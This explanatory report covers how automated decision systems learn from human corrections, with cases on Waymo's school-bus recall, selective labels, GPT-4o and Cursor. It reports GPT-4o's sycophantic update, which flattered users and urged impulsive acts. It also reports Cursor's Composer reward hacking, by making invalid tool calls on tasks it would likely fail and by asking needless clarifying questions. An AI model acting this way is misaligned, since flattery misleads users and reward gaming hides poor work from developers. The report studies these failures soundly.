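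US rules for medical devices also cover near misses. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a malfunction that would likely contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it harmed nobody this time. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so a manufacturer may never hear about a near miss in a hospital.

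The FDA can also approve changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan describing the intended changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Article 43(4) of the AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment don't require a new one. A similar plan for the payslip reader could let the provider add new layouts whenever the reader passed the stored tests. It would be less useful for a fault that needed a kind of repair nobody had foreseen.

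### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, develops, owns and operates its driverless taxis. Conditions for fixing errors were unusually good because the company that saw the errors could also fix them, and no contract or confidentiality rule prevented it from doing so.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the fault. The cars had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo rolled out widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

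Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case of the fault on 22 September, though the company only recognised it later. In October, engineers investigated why cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a repair outside the normal schedule. After validating the repair, Waymo installed it in stages on all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

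People outside the company were reporting errors at the same time. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded the violations. The school district, Austin ISD, told Waymo in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that it had counted 19 by 20 November.

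Waymo told the district on 5 November that the updates were in place, but the district counted five more violations after that, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo didn't finish installing the repair until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars that didn't have it yet. The regulator lacked a clear answer too, and on 24 November, a week after the last installation, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on the regulator's behalf whether it had a software fix.

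The school district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix for a different fault, which could send cars into closed freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA.

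Violations continued after the repair. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 23 by late January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

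The November repair could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped and a person gave the wrong answer. The assistant may have overlooked clear signals, or the screen may have shown them badly. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and some of these may predate the faulty release, so there may be other causes.

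In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number is confidential in the published filing.

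The repair may have worked even though most incidents came after it. The fault was widespread for about nine weeks, and nearly a year passed between the repair and the new inquiry. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the 50 weeks after the repair, 60% would have come after it, even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost three quarters. A proper comparison requires the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus, which the regulator requested in December 2025.

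Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is some evidence of improvement, but citations don't cover every violation. The first known case in September 2025 didn't lead to one.

### Measuring whether reports lead to repairs

An organisation can measure how long it takes to repair a fault, but it has to count from the first report. Suppose the cleaner complained to the invented office on 1 July and the provider installed the repair on 20 July, 19 days later. If another caseworker had already reversed a similar refusal on 4 May and noted only "new evidence", the repair actually took 77 days. The office should correct the starting date whenever an investigation finds an earlier report, as Waymo did with its case of 22 September.

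Checking whether an error recurs takes two counts, one of the cause and one of the harm. The office could count misread pay periods per 1,000 payslips and wrongful refusals of any kind per 1,000 applications. If Waymo had counted only errors from its prediction software, it would have missed the car that drove on because of a remote assistant's answer.

The office can also track the share of overrides for which someone has found a cause. If it has found causes for 270 of the month's 339 overrides, the share is 80%. A low share means that officers are correcting cases but the office is learning little from them. Staff can easily inflate the figure by recording "reviewer" as the cause every time, so a second person should diagnose a sample of the same cases without seeing the first answer. The office should also count the diagnosed causes that nobody has repaired after three months, because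 it could find the cause of every override and still not fix a faulty document reader.

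## Training the system on reviewers' corrections

Some errors come from the model itself, and repairing a document reader won't remove them. Suppose the invented office's system refuses many students whose income is below the limit, even though it reads their documents correctly and applies the right rules. The provider can then train the model on the officers' corrections, either in batches or continually.

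### Batch and online training

In batch retraining, the provider collects examples over weeks or months, checks them, and trains a new version of the model. In online training, the software trains the model on new feedback as it arrives, so the model keeps changing while people use it.

| Step in the invented office | Batch retraining | Online training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting feedback | Officers' corrections and confirmations from three months | Each correction or confirmation as an officer makes it |
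| Turning it into a label or reward | A second officer settles doubtful cases first | The software converts it at once |
| Updating the model | Many passes over all the examples | A small change after each case or small group of cases |
| Checking before release | A full test on cases kept out of training | A quick automatic test, or none |
| Rolling back | The provider reinstalls the previous version | The provider restores a saved copy and deletes the feedback that did the damage, or the model will learn the same thing again |

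An officer who changes "not eligible" to "eligible" supplies a label, which is the right answer for that case. Other feedback supplies only a reward, a number that rates the output without correcting it, as when a user clicks thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply.

Batch and online training can use the same update:

new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine its outputs. The loss L measures how far those outputs are from the labels. Its gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the update moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the step size.

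A very simple model might have one weight for being a student and give a student a 90% chance of being "not eligible". If an officer changes the label to "eligible", training on that correction with a learning rate of 0.1 and the usual loss for such models lowers the weight by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the officer wrongly confirms the refusal, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A surprising label changes the model more than an expected one, but each wrong confirmation still makes the model slightly more likely to refuse the next student.

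Online training puts corrections to use sooner. If the model wrongly refuses 30 students a month and the provider retrains it every three months, about 90 students may be affected before the new version arrives. A model trained online might improve within days, but wrong labels would also change it before a second officer could correct them.

The office doesn't have much feedback to learn from either. Its officers make about 17 overrides a day, one or two of them wrong, and a single confused officer could supply most of the labels for an unusual kind of case. Batch retraining suits the office better than online training, which makes more sense for a product with millions of users, where one bad output does little harm.

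The office can run the old and new versions side by side, as with the repaired document reader. If their labels differ on 300 of a month's 10,000 applications and the new version is right on 200 of those 300, it removes 200 errors and adds 100. Reading the 300 applications takes the team about three days, and the officers shouldn't know which version produced which label. Someone should also check who the 100 applicants with new errors are, because the new version may make fewer errors on students but more on the self-employed.

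### Cases without a label

The office knows the right answer only for cases that somebody has checked, and those cases aren't a random selection. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In one month, officers review the 2,000 low-confidence outputs, of which 440 are wrong, and an auditor reads a random 400 of the 8,000 high-confidence ones, of which 8 are wrong. The error rate among the 2,400 checked cases is 18.7%, although the true rate across all 10,000 is 6%.

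Five-sixths of the checked cases come from the low-confidence group, which makes up only a fifth of all applications. A model trained on these cases without adjusting for this imbalance may get better at assessing applications from couriers with irregular income and worse at assessing those from ordinary employees.

Weighting each checked case by one divided by its chance of being checked restores the proportions. Officers check every low-confidence output, so each of those cases counts once. The auditor checks one high-confidence output in 20, so each case she checks counts 20 times. Her 8 errors therefore stand for 160, and adding the officers' 440 gives the true total of 600.

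The 400 audits take the team almost four days, and the estimate is still rough. One wrong label in the audit counts as 20 wrong labels. Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of being checked, such as files the sampling software skips because they contain a scanned letter.

If the provider saved this work by treating the 7,600 unread outputs as correct, it would put about 152 errors into the training data as right answers. The other outputs would teach the model to repeat what it already does.

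### Labels that the output has influenced

Weighting gives the right total only if the labels are accurate, and automation bias makes some of them wrong. The officers confirm 132 of the 440 wrong outputs they review, and these would enter the training data as correct. They also change 31 correct outputs to wrong ones, so 163 of the 2,000 labels, or about 8%, are wrong.

These mistakes can be hard to see in the totals. Suppose the auditor makes mistakes at the same rates as the officers. On average she finds 5.6 of the 8 errors in her sample and wrongly marks 7.8 correct outputs as errors. Weighted by 20, her 13.4 supposed errors count as 269, which brings the total to 608 when added to the officers' 339 overrides. The true number is 600, so the total looks about right, but 188 of the 608 are correct outputs marked as wrong, and 180 real errors are missing because an officer or the auditor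 marked them as correct.

Officers may detect 70% of errors on average but still miss most errors of some types. Suppose the system refuses a group of eligible students and officers correct only 40% of these refusals. The other 60% are labelled "not eligible". The simple model's weight stops changing, on average, when the predicted chance of "not eligible" matches the share of files with that label, so the model settles at 60% and keeps refusing these students. If officers corrected 70% of the refusals, it would settle at 30% and grant support. At the 40% correction rate, more labels of the same quality would not help. Wrong confirmations can also make the model more confident, so that fewer of these students' files reach an officer the next month.

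The remedy is to have officers decide some cases without seeing the system's output, and to have a second officer settle those where the first officer and the system disagree. At half an hour each, 200 blind decisions take 100 hours, or nearly two days of the whole team's time.

If the office can collect only a few of these independent labels, it should use them for testing. When officers' ordinary labels serve as the right answers in a test, a new version of the system that copies the officers' mistakes scores higher than one that avoids them.

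### Outcomes that the decision prevents or delays

A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. An auditor can't find the answer in the file later, as they could with an unread benefits file. If the model wrongly treats warehouse workers as bad risks, the bank refuses them and gets no repayment data that would show the error. Retraining on the loans the bank did grant won't correct this.

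The bank can grant loans to a small random share of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it does this for 50 people, 15 don't repay, and each default costs 2,000 euros. The bank loses 30,000 euros, less the interest from the others, and learns that about 30% of this group default, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 44%. The experiment also leaves 15 people with debts they can't pay, so the bank should keep the loans small.

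A benefits office can't lawfully pay support to people at random, but it can investigate a random sample of refusals more thoroughly than usual, for instance by asking for missing documents. This takes officers' time and bothers the applicants. The sample also leaves out students who no longer apply because they have heard that students always get refused. To notice them, the office would have to compare its applications with outside figures, such as the number of students in the town.

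Some outcomes become known only long after the decision. An applicant may appeal after two months, and a borrower may stop paying after two years. A provider that counts a decision as correct because nobody has appealed yet will train the model on errors that have not yet been discovered. It can wait until the appeal deadline has passed, but then the model is not trained on a new problem until months after the problem began. A bank could use an early sign such as a missed first payment, although some people who miss one payment later repay in full.

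### False feedback

People may also give false feedback on purpose. Users of a platform can report posts as hate speech merely because they dislike them, and a model trained on those reports may then remove similar posts automatically. In the invented office, an officer who wanted less work could confirm every output, which would raise the model's confidence so that fewer cases reached her queue.

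The provider can limit how much any one person's feedback counts, train only on labels that someone else has verified, and test every version on a fixed set of cases that users can't influence. Verification takes time, which removes much of the advantage of online training. Limiting each person's feedback discards honest feedback from the people who report the most.

### User ratings and flattery in GPT-4o

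Honest feedback can still train a model to behave badly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes and went through tests before release. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably added to the sycophancy because they can favour agreeable replies.

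The automated tests looked good before the release, and the small number of users who got the new version in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went by the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was a weak check because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings counted in both the test and the training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in the test whether its replies were better or just more flattering. The invented office would make the same mistake if it trained and tested its system on applicants' ratings, since most people would prefer a wrongful grant to a rightful refusal.

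OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and had evidence by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results look good.

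### Cursor's training on accepted suggestions

Cursor, a program for writing code, has trained its models several times a day on users' reactions. SpaceX bought it in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

The method began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion earns on average

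0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model does better to show nothing in the second case.

The update resembles the one for labels, with the reward R in place of the right answer:

new weights = old weights + η × R × ∇log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model chooses action a (such as a particular suggestion) in situation s (the state of the programmer's code). A positive reward makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely.

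The formula works only with reactions to the current version of the model, because an updated model would make different suggestions. Cursor therefore had to release each new version to users before it could train the next one. This took one and a half to two hours, and Cursor had more than 400 million requests a day to learn from.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the previous model and programmers worked as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions to dismiss.

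An accepted suggestion isn't necessarily a good one. GitHub, whose Copilot competes with Cursor, says in *The road to better completions* that focusing on acceptance rates could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to count how many of the accepted characters programmers kept, in addition to measuring acceptance. Cursor's full reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion.

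Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an AI agent that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours, after running automated tests to check it for serious deterioration. In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

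Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Because these examples never received a negative reward, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. This is the selective labels problem with an extra difficulty, since Composer's own behaviour determined which cases went unlabelled. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

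In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. But someone has to notice the hack first. Cursor caught the clarifying questions because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, whereas the users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like a sycophantic model. OpenAI took about three days to recognise its mistake, long enough for a model on Tab's schedule to go through 36 to 48 further updates based on its users' approval.

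Reward hacking can also occur when a model is trained on artificial tasks instead of with real users. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2, and found that creating tasks on that scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking.

### Learning with a limited number of reviewers

A system can also learn which cases to defer to a person while it is in use. It gets labels only for the cases it defers, and each of those lengthens the queue.

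*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) gives a mathematical model of how online platforms can divide moderation between an AI system and human reviewers. It cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which is about 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. In the model, the system decides whether to keep or remove each post, whether to send it to a reviewer, and which waiting post the reviewer sees next.

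Their method sends a post to a reviewer if the harm expected from letting the system's decision stand is greater than the loss from the congestion that one more post would cause. It estimates that congestion from the number of similar posts already waiting, so it sends fewer posts when the queue is long.

The version that learns also reserves one place in the queue for a post whose label would be especially useful for later decisions, and moves that post to the front. Standard learning methods account only for how much a review would help with the post at hand, so they may never send reviewers a type of post that the system gets wrong if each post of that type seems to matter little.

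Lykouris and Weng prove limits on how much more loss their methods incur than a benchmark based on the true risks. If harmful posts stayed visible for 100 times as long, the extra loss of a system run only by AI or only by people could grow 100-fold, while the limit for their basic method would grow only tenfold. In simulations, their methods also did better than rules that don't account for the queue. They used no real reviewers and assumed that reviewers always recognise a harmful post.

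*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) applies the idea to language models. A model answers a question 20 times, and the share of matching answers serves as its confidence. The system then either gives the answer or sends the question to a queue of experts. The system learns only how far to trust each level of confidence, and the language model never changes.

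The paper's method, KL-PBD, uses a cautious lower limit for the accuracy at each level instead of the share of right answers so far. With that share, if the first few expert reviews at some level happened to find right answers, the system would stop deferring those questions and never get the labels that could show that its accuracy estimate was too high.

Suppose experts have confirmed 8 out of 10 answers at one level. In a run of 100,000 questions, the method's formula puts the lower limit on accuracy at only about 10%, so the system will normally keep deferring to the experts. After 800 right answers out of 1,000, the lower limit is about 73%. The paper's experiments use penalties of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each step a question waits. With these penalties, deferral is never worthwhile above an accuracy of about 69%, so the system now answers by itself. When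 the lower limit is below about 69%, the system defers less if the experts have a long queue.

Saketos and colleagues tested this on two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical exam questions. On the medical questions, the two models shown in the main results were right only 79% and 68% of the time even when all 20 answers matched. Using the confidence score without correction led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of the new method. On the mathematics questions, the score was much more informative, and using it uncorrected worked about as well as KL-PBD. The experts were simulated with stored answers that were always right, so this test didn't involve human reviewers either.

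*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more cautious rule. In the invented office, if an officer has marked monthly incomes of 1,200 and 1,500 euros as eligible, the system may decide every income between them but must ask the officer about 1,550. This never produces an error if each answer covers one unbroken range and the officer is always right. Real files differ in hundreds of ways, so very few new ones would lie between old ones in every respect. The paper therefore offers a looser version that guesses more often and can be wrong.

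### Reviewers whose skill changes

The assumption that reviewers are always right is the main weakness of all three papers. Reviewers make mistakes, and their error rate can change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared about 83% of the healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

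Mou and colleagues train a deferral system on sequences of cases so that it can learn when a reviewer's decisions tend to get worse. The system also uses whether the reviewer was right on recent deferred cases, if that is known. When the reviewer seems tired, the system decides more cases itself.

The researchers compared this with ordinary learned deferral on three tasks.

| Task | Reviewer | Result with ordinary deferral | Result with the new method |
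| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the object in a photo | Simulated, with the accuracy curves of three real annotators | 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% right | 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% right |
| Finding disease on chest X-rays | Simulated, with a pattern from a study of tired radiologists | 0.792 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) | 0.836 |
| Recognising hate speech | Simulated, with three invented patterns | 90.7%, 91.1% and 93.0% right | 92.1%, 92.5% and 93.9% right |

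The researchers exaggerated the radiologists' decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain on ordinary working days may be smaller. For the photos, they also replayed the three annotators' actual answers. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last could be due to chance. The annotators weren't working with the system when they gave those answers, and Mou and colleagues say that it still needs testing with real clinicians or moderators.

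Most of the benefit on the photos came from the learned time pattern. Leaving out all information about the reviewer's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. That information mattered more when the reviewer departed from the usual pattern, but it exists only for deferred cases. A system that stopped deferring to a tired officer could not detect that she had recovered after lunch, so it should still send her a case now and then. The office would also have to record how often each officer is right at each hour of the day, and a manager could easily misuse those records. Mou and colleagues want to restrict their use to the deferral decision.

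### Feedback loops under the AI Act

Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also take suitable measures against any of these "feedback loops" that remain. This duty and the Act's other high-risk duties apply to benefits systems from 2 December 2027.

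An online system that trained on the 132 wrong outputs the officers confirmed would be a clear example, because the outputs influenced the officers' labels and those labels would shape the next outputs. It is less clear whether a system "continues to learn" if the provider retrains it every three months and tests each version before release. The same loop can arise more slowly there, so a careful provider would take the same precautions.

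Article 15(5) also requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit weaknesses and alter the systems' outputs or performance. This may not cover an officer who confirms every output to shorten her queue, because she is an authorised user.

The Act doesn't prescribe a particular remedy for feedback loops. A provider can't weight the cases or separate independent labels from influenced ones unless the office has recorded how it selected each case and whether the officer saw the output before deciding. The office should add both facts to the decision record from the beginning, since nobody can reliably reconstruct them when retraining starts.
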